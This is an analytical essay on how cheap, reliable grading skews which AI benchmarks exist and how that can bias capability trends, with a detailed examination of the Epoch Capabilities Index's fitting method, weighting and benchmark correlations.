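# How ease of grading selects the benchmarks behind AI capability trends

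## Why cheap grading decides which benchmarks are built and counted

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers run a model on the tasks and publish its score, usually the percentage it got right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, breaks each one down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, meaning the model's answer has to be the same as the one on file. The grader is whatever applies the metric, whether a few lines of code or a lawyer with twenty years of practice.

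A single benchmark can measure progress for only a short time. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, Rein, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, says that models usually do badly on a benchmark at first, then developers improve them until the best models score about as high as the benchmark's errors allow. After that, its scores no longer show which of the best models is better. Analysts who want to follow AI over many years therefore combine each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, called a composite index. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the company Artificial Analysis has its own index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the response format and scoring method of each component.

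An index can include only benchmarks that exist, and somebody had to pay for the grading of each one. Gradability is how cheaply and reliably a grader, ideally a program, can score an answer to a task. A checkable task is one whose result can be marked right or wrong by a program or against an answer key. A hard-to-grade task needs expert judgement, long observation or real use to score. Gradability selection occurs when a dataset holds too many cheaply scored tasks because the others cost too much to score.

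### Four ways to grade an answer

An answer key is the cheapest grader because a program can compare two strings at negligible cost. The main expense is paying people to write the questions and work out the answers, and it rises as models improve. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites two analyses arguing that answer keys for hard questions become unaffordable or impossible to write once models surpass the people writing them. A key also covers only the final answer. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models that gave correct final answers in mathematics often had no valid argument for them.

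Software can be graded with unit tests, short programs that run the submitted code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard coding benchmark, uses them. Each problem comes from a resolved bug report in a public Python project. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Others check that nothing else has broken. The fix counts only if every test passes.

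This sounds watertight, and three engineers had reviewed every candidate problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests insisted on particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a perfectly good repair would fail unless the model happened to guess the name. (The auditors picked problems that a strong model kept failing. The flaw rate across all 500 is probably much lower.)

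Tests also pass some bad work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines the test code of all 25 public Integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work. In 13 of them, a submission can alter established content from the source data and still pass every test. One task is to write a script that uploads a table of users. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the rows with the original table.

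When work has no single right answer, a second AI model can grade it with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and broke the replications down into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. Each paper's rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of that paper's authors. The best-value model judge then scored 0.83 against expert graders on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

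In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested how much grading depends on the model judge and how much on the rubric, using open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Cheaper models graded as consistently as expensive ones. Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. Removing the official answer as well cut reliability from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means that judges are interchangeable, and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. Lin had no human graders to compare with, so the figures concern consistency more than correctness. They suggest that model judges rely partly on an answer key, which somebody still has to work out.

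Even with a reference solution, model judges pass some bad work. Grayzel had three cheap models mark olympiad proofs. Under the strictest rule, which required all three to agree, human graders had failed roughly one in seven of the proofs the models passed. Rubrics can also miss differences in quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated legal work at three intended levels of quality. When practising lawyers chose the better of two documents, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, compared with 0.150 when they scored the same work against a rubric. The intended order is a somewhat artificial measure of legal quality, because it came from prompting a model to write better and worse versions, but the gap is large and also appeared with AI graders.

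That leaves expert review, which can catch faults that no rubric writer foresaw, but experts may disagree about what counts as a fault. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts comparing pieces of work agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an experimental automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Similarly, most of the model judges tested in *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional reasoning, agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other.

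Prices differ far more than agreement rates do. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, supplies one of the figures below.

| What the grader marks | Grader | Cost of one marking |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proof (Grayzel) | Cheap open model | $0.0016 |
| Olympiad proof (Grayzel) | Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.162 |
| Long research report (*DRBench Pro*) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.27 |
| Replication of a research paper (Starace and colleagues) | o3-mini with a rubric | about $66 |
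| Replication of a research paper (Starace and colleagues) | Human expert | tens of hours |
| Legal work (Yang and colleagues) | Practising lawyer | about $16 of time, on average |
| Comparison of professional work (*GDPval*) | Expert in the occupation | over an hour |

The replication task gives the clearest comparison because only the grader changes. At $100 an hour, twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000, or thirty times the model's April 2025 price. Specialists can charge much more, up to $500 an hour for oncologists according to *Metric Match* (2026). Rubrics are also getting cheaper to write. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) puts a clinician's rubric at about $29.50 and a model's at $0.02. Some work that was hard to grade is therefore becoming checkable, although Lin's result is a reason to doubt that the change is as large as the prices suggest.

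### Four points where gradability acts

Ease of grading first matters when people decide which benchmarks to build. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences, up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact match for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used it alone. Only 17.1% used model judges, and 3.1% used them alone. For human ratings, the figures were 13.0% and 1.8%. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions exclusively from readily accessible datasets.

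Those counts show the skew but not its cause, and they predate most current benchmarks for AI agents. What benchmark builders have written is better evidence of their motives. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich 2026), which draws on the experience of contributors to the agent benchmark Terminal Bench, lists "verifiable" among the requirements of a good task. Rein gives three reasons why METR concentrates on software: the risks that worry METR most involve software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research; developers put much of their effort into those areas; and benchmarks are much easier to build where a program can verify the output. Only the third reason concerns ease of grading, so METR would presumably have measured a good deal of software anyway.

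Each new model's outputs must be graded, so the cost of grading decides which benchmarks supply many scores. GDPval's open set has 220 tasks. At over an hour per expert comparison, comparing one output per task takes more than 220 hours for a single model. A hundred models would take more than 22,000 hours, or about eleven years of full-time work. By contrast, *DRBench Pro* graded 2,304 reports with a model judge for $629. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that GDPval results commonly reach the public through GDPval-AA, a version with automated grading. Artificial Analysis also lists that version. *ProfBench* (2025), another set of professional tasks, says that a fresh round of expert annotation would be the ideal check on its judge but was resource-intensive, and reports a statistical test on the existing labels instead.

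Long tasks can also drop out of the record because each run is expensive, whatever the grading costs. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one attempt at having AI agents write a C compiler at about $20,000. The result is easy enough to check by seeing whether it compiles the test program.

A benchmark with few scores is of little use to an index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a method for stitching benchmarks of different difficulty and date onto one scale, using models that were tested on several of them. The main practical constraint is data, since the method needs enough models per benchmark and enough overlap between benchmarks. An expert-graded test with scores from only four models provides very little of that data.

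Weighting adds to the effect. In a plain average of benchmarks, ten mathematics tests count ten times as much as one test of legal drafting, even though nobody chose that weighting. Stitching fits a curve to each benchmark instead of averaging, but it too can use only the scores that exist, and the *Rosetta Stone* paper acknowledges that its own selection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. These imbalances matter because benchmarks mostly, but not always, move together. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that progress from larger models on one benchmark can go with worse performance on another, which a single composite score hides.

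Ease of grading also affects how models are trained. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that passed. A program that can grade a benchmark can also supply the reward. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make this training easier: people agree on what a good solution is; checking takes seconds; many checks can run at once; the results closely match actual quality; and solutions can be scored by degree, not only passed or failed. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks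 of the past ten years have the first four.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks. If hardly anyone builds benchmarks for tasks that are hard to verify, there is no comparison group, and the record would look the same if AI were improving equally at everything. The proposed mechanism is more persuasive. Andrej Karpathy argued in November 2025 that verifiability is the most predictive feature of what a neural network can learn to do well, because it determines how far an AI can practise. Kapoor and colleagues add that training runs increasingly resemble benchmarks, and that Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a training platform.

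There are two reasons to expect the divide to be less sharp than Wei's law implies. First, people can make some tasks easier to verify. Wei's example is competition mathematics, where an answer key makes a hard check trivial, and developers now also build rewards from rubrics, as Yang and colleagues describe. Second, practice on checkable tasks may improve performance on tasks that are harder to check. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on, but treats transfer to harder-to-verify tasks as an open question.

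### How the selection changes a trend

How benchmarks are built, run and weighted determines how much of a dataset is checkable. Training affects how fast the checkable skills grow compared with the others. The slope of a capability trend is distorted only when both effects are present.

Let v be the share of checkable tasks in the dataset, and w their share in the work that the index is meant to represent. Ability on checkable tasks grows by g_c points a year, and ability on hard-to-grade tasks by g_u. Then:

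measured slope = v·g_c + (1 − v)·g_u

true slope = w·g_c + (1 − w)·g_u

Subtract the second from the first and most of it cancels:

slope error = (v − w)(g_c − g_u)

In a hypothetical case, 90% of the dataset is checkable (v = 0.9) but only 30% of the work is (w = 0.3). Checkable skills improve by 1.0 point a year and the others by 0.5. The index then rises by 0.95 points a year while the true figure is 0.65, so measured progress is nearly 50% faster than real progress. The error is the difference between v and w times the difference between the growth rates, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 points a year.

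The error in the slope is a product, so it is zero when either factor is zero. A badly skewed dataset therefore gives the right slope if both kinds of skill grow at the same rate, though it can still give the wrong level. Suppose models improve at everything but always score 40 points higher on checkable tasks. The index is then 0.6 × 40 = 24 points too high every year, but its slope is correct. Evidence that AI does worse on messy work than on benchmarks doesn't show that the trend is too steep unless the gap is also widening.

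A high correlation between benchmarks doesn't show that the skills they measure improve at the same rate. Epoch AI explains that its index works because scores correlate highly, even across nominally different domains. But if one skill rises steadily by 1.0 point a year and another by 0.5, their correlation is still 1. The published correlations also come only from benchmarks that somebody found worth building.

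The index can also understate growth. If hard-to-grade skills instead gain 1.0 a year and checkable ones 0.5, the index rises by 0.55 a year while the true rate is 0.85. Saturation has a similar effect even when both kinds of skill grow equally fast. Scores on checkable benchmarks stop near 100% while the underlying skill keeps improving, so a plain average flattens.

The index overstates acceleration more than it overstates steady growth. In the first example, if checkable skills speed up from 1.0 to 2.0 points a year while the others stay at 0.5, the measured slope rises from 0.95 to 1.85 and the true slope rises from 0.65 to 0.95. The acceleration is real, but the index shows three times as much of it as there is, because v is three times w.

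So far v has been fixed, but in a real dataset it usually changes, because people retire old benchmarks and add new ones. The measured slope then also includes the yearly change in v multiplied by the gap in level between the two kinds of task. Suppose models always score 60 on checkable tasks and 20 on the rest. If the checkable share of the dataset rises from 50% to 90% over four years, a plain average rises from 40 to 56, or four points a year, even though the models haven't improved. Cheap model judges could now produce the opposite effect. An index that starts to include professional tasks on which models score lower will dip or flatten, even though the dataset has become more representative. Stitching is largely meant to prevent these distortions by estimating how hard each new benchmark is before counting it.

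The value of w depends on what the index is for, while everything else in the formula describes the models or the dataset. METR's main concern is AI that speeds up AI research, much of which is programming, so a dataset that is 90% checkable might be close to right for that purpose. With w = 0.9, the slope error in the invented example is zero. For an index of all paid work, w is surely lower, but how much lower depends on whether one counts tasks, hours or wages, and on how one measures the skew of existing benchmarks across occupations. An index of general capability with no stated population of work has no definite w, so the size of its error is also undefined.

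## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an index of general capability that doesn't specify what population of work it represents. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares it to an IQ test, which summarises broad ability rather than performance on specific skills. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which three researchers at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind published in November 2025 with Google DeepMind's funding. The method doesn't take an average, so skills that improve at different speeds don't affect the index's slope as they would affect an average's. Adding benchmarks on which progress is slow may not slow the index at all.

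### From many scores to one scale

One equation predicts the score of AI model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the AI model's latent capability, the unobserved number that the index estimates. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. α_b is the benchmark's steepness (Epoch calls it the slope), which sets how fast scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, x is 0 and the predicted score is 50%. The predicted score is close to 100% for a model far above that level and close to 0% for one far below it.

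Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates steepness with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the current ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a steepness of 0.21, while WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a steepness of 0.08. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

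Researchers know only the scores and have to estimate everything else from them. The 2025 paper starts every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates.

This procedure can compare models that no single benchmark compares well. In data from Epoch AI, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 92% on GSM8K's word problems and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of much harder competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. GSM8K is too easy to measure GPT-5 and FrontierMath is too hard for GPT-4, but many models released between the two took pairs of these tests that are adjacent in difficulty, and their scores indicate how large the gaps between the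 tests are.

The scores alone do not fix the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every steepness. The paper therefore anchors the scale to WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense in which the model decides which of two nouns belongs in a gap, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. Each additional unit of capability then multiplies the predicted odds of success on WinoGrande by e, or about 2.7. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

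The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 entries, so about four in five are missing, and the average model has seven scores. The paper leaves out any model scored on three or fewer benchmarks because such a model does little to connect one benchmark with another.

### What the index now contains

Epoch has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model, described in *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model*, a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry dated 4 November 2026. The equation is the same, but the new method estimates a range of plausible values for each parameter, and Epoch publishes each AI model's average value with a 90% interval. Each benchmark also has its own noise term, which measures how widely scores scatter around the prediction. Two AI models now fix the scale instead of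 WinoGrande, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The list of benchmarks has grown too. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It doesn't say how each benchmark is graded, but the type of task and the published metric usually settle the matter. Sorted that way, the list looks roughly like this:

| Main grader | Benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | FrontierMath (four entries), GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, SimpleQA Verified, Chess Puzzles, Mystery Game Puzzles, Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, Fiction.liveBench, GeoBench, SimpleBench, VPCT, Adversarial NLI, ARC AI2, BBH, GSM8K, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, MMLU, OpenBookQA, PIQA, ScienceQA, SuperGLUE, TriviaQA, WinoGrande | 30 |
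| Program that runs or inspects the work | SWE-bench Verified, MirrorCode, Earthborne Rangers, Aider Polyglot, BALROG, CadEval, Cybench, DeepSWE, ExploitBench, GSO, METR Time Horizons, OSWorld, OSWorld 2.0, PostTrainBench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, The Agent Company, WeirdML | 17 |
| Model judge, alone or alongside tests | APEX-Agents, CL-bench, CL-bench Life, DeepResearchBench, FrontierCode, Lech Mazur Writing | 6 |
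| Human experts | GDPval, Remote Labor Index | 2 |
| Unclassified | DTBench, LMCA, ProofBench, Surface Evolver Bench | 4 |

About four in five of the benchmarks are checkable. A few mix grading methods and could be placed one row higher or lower, but no plausible reclassification would change the overall pattern. The two expert-graded benchmarks add something new, because none of the metrics listed in the 2025 paper relied on human graders.

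Epoch's running costs explain part of the skew. The paper says that a benchmark must be easy to run before Epoch will run it in-house, and Epoch gives convenience as one reason for starting with GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and MATH Level 5. All 13 in-house entries are graded with an answer key or by a program. For outside benchmarks, Epoch instead gives priority to economically valuable tasks that would be too expensive for it to run. Both expert-graded entries are outside benchmarks, so they depend on someone else continuing to pay the graders.

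The index requires every score to lie between 0 and 1, which also excludes some benchmarks based on human judgement. Leaderboards such as WebDev Arena ask people to vote for the better of two outputs, then use the votes to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Epoch omits them because Elo ratings don't fit that range. It includes GDPval, whose experts compare a model's work with a human professional's, because this produces a percentage of wins.

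According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch added 34 of them to build a separate cyber index. Difficulty of grading can't fully explain why the general index has so few, because a program can often check whether an attack worked.

Epoch adjusts some benchmark scores before fitting the index. It found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, and in 40% of those in Tier 4. It therefore rescales scores on that version so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%, which turns a score of 40% on Tiers 1–3 into about 70%. Where a model has results on the corrected version, Epoch uses those instead. It also rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero.

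The authors acknowledge that, besides leaning towards mathematics and reasoning, their benchmarks often lack realism and are far from covering all economically useful work. They suggest that users with other purposes choose their own benchmarks or assign weights deliberately.

Critics more often object that developers may publish only their best results, which is a different kind of selection. Epoch responds that it runs many tests itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, which also publish results unfavorable to developers. This answers the objection fairly well for recent models, since only 14 of the 59 benchmarks rely on developers' reports, and all of those except Cybench date from 2022 or earlier. Selective reporting would therefore mainly raise the estimates for early models, which would make early progress look slower. But independent testing can't correct for how the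 benchmarks' tasks were chosen.

Epoch AI accepts that developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and that the index therefore overestimates some models. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. The 2025 paper tested for the problem by comparing benchmarks that major developers had publicised with benchmarks they had not. Measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised set, which is less than three months of progress at the rate the paper found, and the difference was not statistically significant. The test is small, and it reveals little about gradability because the benchmarks that developers hadn't publicised also included several tasks that a program can score, such as a geography guessing game and computer-aided design.

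### Weights that nobody chose

The benchmarks have unequal influence on the index, even though Epoch doesn't assign them weights. In the least-squares version, each score adds one squared error to the total, so a benchmark with 100 scores adds 20 times as many terms as one with five. The two expert-graded benchmarks make up 3% of the list, but they can't directly affect the estimates for models that no expert has graded.

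Splitting a benchmark also changes its influence. The paper gives the example of dividing one benchmark arbitrarily into two of similar difficulty. The questions are the same, but each model now has two scores, so the benchmark counts about twice as much. This happens because the index uses a benchmark's average score and not the results on individual questions, which many benchmarks don't publish. FrontierMath's four entries don't count four times, because a corrected score replaces the old one. But a model can still have one score for Tiers 1–3 and another for Tier 4, so FrontierMath can count as two benchmarks because of how its makers divided it.

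A third source of weight is steepness, and its effect is larger than one might expect. Suppose the benchmark parameters are already known and the task is to estimate one model's capability. If p is the predicted score, the least-squares weight of the actual score is approximately

(α_b · p(1 − p))²

because α_b · p(1 − p) is the rate at which the predicted score changes with capability. Near the midpoint, then, a score from ARC-AGI has (0.21/0.08)² ≈ 7 times the weight of a score from WeirdML. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% but only about 0.03 at 97%, so benchmarks that a model has nearly solved, or barely begun to solve, tell the fit little about that model.

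The current Bayesian model also divides a score's weight by the square of the benchmark's noise, so a benchmark that is twice as noisy as an equally steep one gets a quarter of the weight. Epoch AI describes this as giving more weight to benchmarks that carry the most signal. The weighting is sensible for estimating an ability that all the benchmarks share, but a benchmark can lose influence because its graders disagree, because it has too few tasks to give a stable average, or because it measures something the other benchmarks don't. Benchmarks of hard-to-grade work are vulnerable to all three problems, although confirming this for the present index would require the actual noise terms for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

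### How slow progress turns into low steepness

A hypothetical index combines two benchmarks, one of coding tasks that a program checks and one of legal drafting that lawyers grade. The best model starts at 12% on each. Each year, the number inside σ rises by 1.0 for coding and by 0.5 for drafting.

| Year | Coding score | Drafting score | Capability with coding as anchor | Capability with drafting as anchor |
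|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | −2 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 27% | 18% | −1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 27% | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 73% | 38% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 88% | 50% | 2 | 0.0 |

If coding is the anchor, with difficulty 0 and steepness 1, its scores alone give a capability that rises from −2 to 2 in four years, or 1.0 a year. Adding the drafting benchmark, whose scores rise more slowly, doesn't lower this trend to 0.75, the average of the two rates. With a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 0.5, drafting has a predicted score of σ(0.5(C − 2)), which is σ(−2), or 12%, in year 0 and σ(0), or 50%, in year 4. This formula reproduces every drafting score in the table exactly without any change to the capabilities, so the trend stays at 1.0 a year.

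The choice of anchor changes the trend, though both versions fit the scores perfectly. If drafting is set to difficulty 0 and steepness 1, the same scores give a trend of 0.5 a year, and coding gets a steepness of 2.

The result holds for any number of benchmarks. Let benchmark b test a skill that starts at s_b and grows by g_b a year, so that its level after t years is s_b + g_b·t. Let the score be σ(a_b(s_b + g_b·t − d_b)), where a_b and d_b are the benchmark's steepness and difficulty measured against that skill. If latent capability is C = c + g·t, then t = (C − c)/g, and substituting this into the score gives

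score = σ(α_b(C − D_b))

α_b = a_b · g_b/g

D_b = c + (g/g_b)(d_b − s_b)

This has the same form as Epoch's equation, with the skill's growth rate, g_b, now part of the benchmark's steepness. One latent number therefore fits all the skills, even if they grow at different rates, as long as each grows steadily.

Epoch anchors the current scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so benchmark data cannot change either value. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about 13½ months after Anthropic released the anchor version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the index rises by nearly 18 points a year between the two by definition. Adding fifty benchmarks of legal drafting would not change that rate. It could change other models' positions relative to these two, but only if progress in drafting followed a different pattern over time, not merely a slower one. Epoch's *FAQ* states that the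 absolute slope of the index is not meaningful and that only changes in slope are.

Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering are a practical example of this. Epoch builds each one by keeping the difficulty and steepness values from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability from its scores in that domain alone. If models had improved twice as fast at mathematics as at everything else, the mathematics benchmarks would already have high steepness values, so the mathematics index would still rise at the general pace. Epoch warns that these indices can't show long-term differences in progress between domains, because the method scales them all to the same overall rate. In the invented example, a "drafting index" and a "coding index" built this way would both rise by 1.0 a year, even as the gap between the drafting and coding scores grew from zero to 38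 percentage points.

The exact result needs several assumptions:

- The skills must keep the same relative speeds. If coding accelerates and drafting doesn't, no single steepness fits drafting both before and after the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* says that tasks that are harder to verify may indeed not have had the same speed-up.
- Models must follow a common path. A developer that specialises in coding will produce models whose drafting scores are lower than the equation predicts.
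- The logistic curve must describe each benchmark's scores.
- Each benchmark needs scores from models of clearly different capability. Four models released in the same month can't reveal how steep a benchmark is.
- The fit must be free to choose the steepness. The penalty in the 2025 method, and the Bayesian model's assumption that steepness values cluster, both restrict it slightly.

When these assumptions fail, the benchmarks imply different capabilities for the same model, and the estimate depends on their weights. For example, a model might score 50% on coding, which implies a capability of 0, and 38% on drafting, which implies a capability of 1. With the two steepness values fixed, the least-squares estimate is about 0.15, much closer to the coding result than to the midpoint of 0.5. Drafting has half the steepness of coding because progress on it was slower, and this gives it about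 a quarter of the weight. So a slow, hard-to-grade benchmark has no effect on the trend while progress is steady, and only a small effect when the pattern changes.

A benchmark can have a low steepness value because progress is slow or because its questions vary widely in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the second cause, which is more familiar. When a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, small gains in capability take a model from solving almost none to solving almost all, so the benchmark is steep. Scores rise gradually if the questions range from easy to very hard. In the derivation above, a_b reflects the spread of questions and g_b/g reflects the speed of progress, but the index estimates only their product. WeirdML may be shallower than ARC-AGI because its tasks vary more, because models have improved more slowly at what it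 tests, or both. Results on individual questions would help to separate these explanations, because the spread of difficulty would be an unlikely cause of slow progress on questions that are almost equally hard.

The assumed shape of the curve also matters more than it appears to. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the size of a step on the ECI scale comes from the logistic curve and not from the data. With that curve, moving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as moving from 73% to 88%. A differently shaped curve would give different steps, and with no assumption about shape, the scores would give little more than a ranking. The data barely distinguish the logistic curve from a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. In the 2025 paper, the straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve explained 86.4%. Lewis thinks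 the choice of curve has little effect on the broad picture, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. It matters more for claims about how large one improvement was compared with another.

In one of the paper's robustness checks, the authors dropped random subsets of the benchmarks 100 times and re-estimated the trend each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that the trend doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks, but not that checkable and hard-to-grade skills improve at the same speed. Most of the benchmarks are checkable, so random subsets of them are mostly checkable too, and the trend could stay the same even if the two kinds of skill improved at different speeds.

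A reader who wants to know how fast AI is improving at legal drafting can convert the index back into scores. Epoch publishes curves of the expected score on individual benchmarks at each ECI level. In the invented example, two more units of capability would raise the coding score from 88% to 98% and the drafting score from 50% to 73%. The steepness value reflects the slow progress in drafting, but the headline trend doesn't show it.

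### What the correlations between benchmarks can show

A natural defence of the index is that the choice of benchmarks matters little because most of them rank models similarly. Epoch AI measured this similarity with rank correlations, where 1 means two benchmarks put the same models in an identical order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

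The agreement is real, and somebody choosing between two models can learn something about their coding from their mathematics scores. But the sample is a problem for claims about all work. Epoch kept only benchmarks that shared at least five models with every other benchmark in the comparison, and a benchmark that is expensive to grade is less likely to pass that filter. About fifteen passed, in the categories of mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The figure of 0.68 therefore describes agreement only among different kinds of widely run benchmarks, and how well they agree with work outside the list remains unmeasured.

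The spread of release dates also inflates the correlations. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a 2025 model will rank above a 2020 model on any two skills. Epoch makes this point and contrasts METR's time-horizon data, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, with Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024. Model rankings on METR's longer series will match those on almost any other benchmark spanning the same years.

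A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose developers release models evenly over three years, and two skills both improve by one point a year. Each model also departs from the trend randomly and independently on each skill, typically by half a point. The correlation between the skills is about 0.75 across all the models, but only about 0.08 among models released within the same six months. A shared time trend could therefore produce a correlation as high as Epoch's 0.73 on its own. That doesn't mean it did, and the higher figure within categories suggests that the benchmarks also measure more specific skills. Correlations among models of similar age would be better evidence of a common ability.

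The same caution applies to how well the index predicts scores. In the 2025 paper, the average R², the share of variation that the equation explains, was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Part of that success comes from telling old models from new ones, which is easy. More importantly, the prediction uses each benchmark's own fitted steepness, so the equation could predict legal drafting scores perfectly even if drafting improved at half the speed of coding, as in the example.

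### What is left after general capability

A single number can't show that a model is unusually good at some tasks for its overall level. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, looked for such strengths and weaknesses using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the one that explains most of the remaining variation. The first component was general capability, which corresponds roughly to the ECI. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models often had high values, which meant strong coding but weak vision and mathematics.

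The 2025 paper found traces of the same pattern in its prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

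Claudiness separates models by their balance of skills. It doesn't measure the difference between checkable and hard-to-grade work, since coding and mathematics are both largely checkable and lie at opposite ends of it. The analysis could also miss a lag in hard-to-grade skills. If every developer's models improved at drafting half as fast as at coding, drafting would still rise and fall with general capability and mostly belong to the first component. A separate component would appear only if some models departed from the common pattern and there were enough benchmarks to detect them.

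Researchers don't agree on how many components there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors in language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. In *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended the ECI's equation to give each model four abilities instead of one, with each benchmark drawing on them in different proportions. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. The lab named the abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (mainly older question-answering tests).

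None of the four axes represents hard-to-grade work. The benchmarks that best define the agentic axis include SWE-Bench Pro, where tests check the code, and the Remote Labor Index, where people judge finished freelance projects. On this evidence, the length and complexity of a task may separate models more than how it is graded. But the lab had scores for only 6% of possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. Without added assumptions about which human groups and model versions should be stronger, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes.

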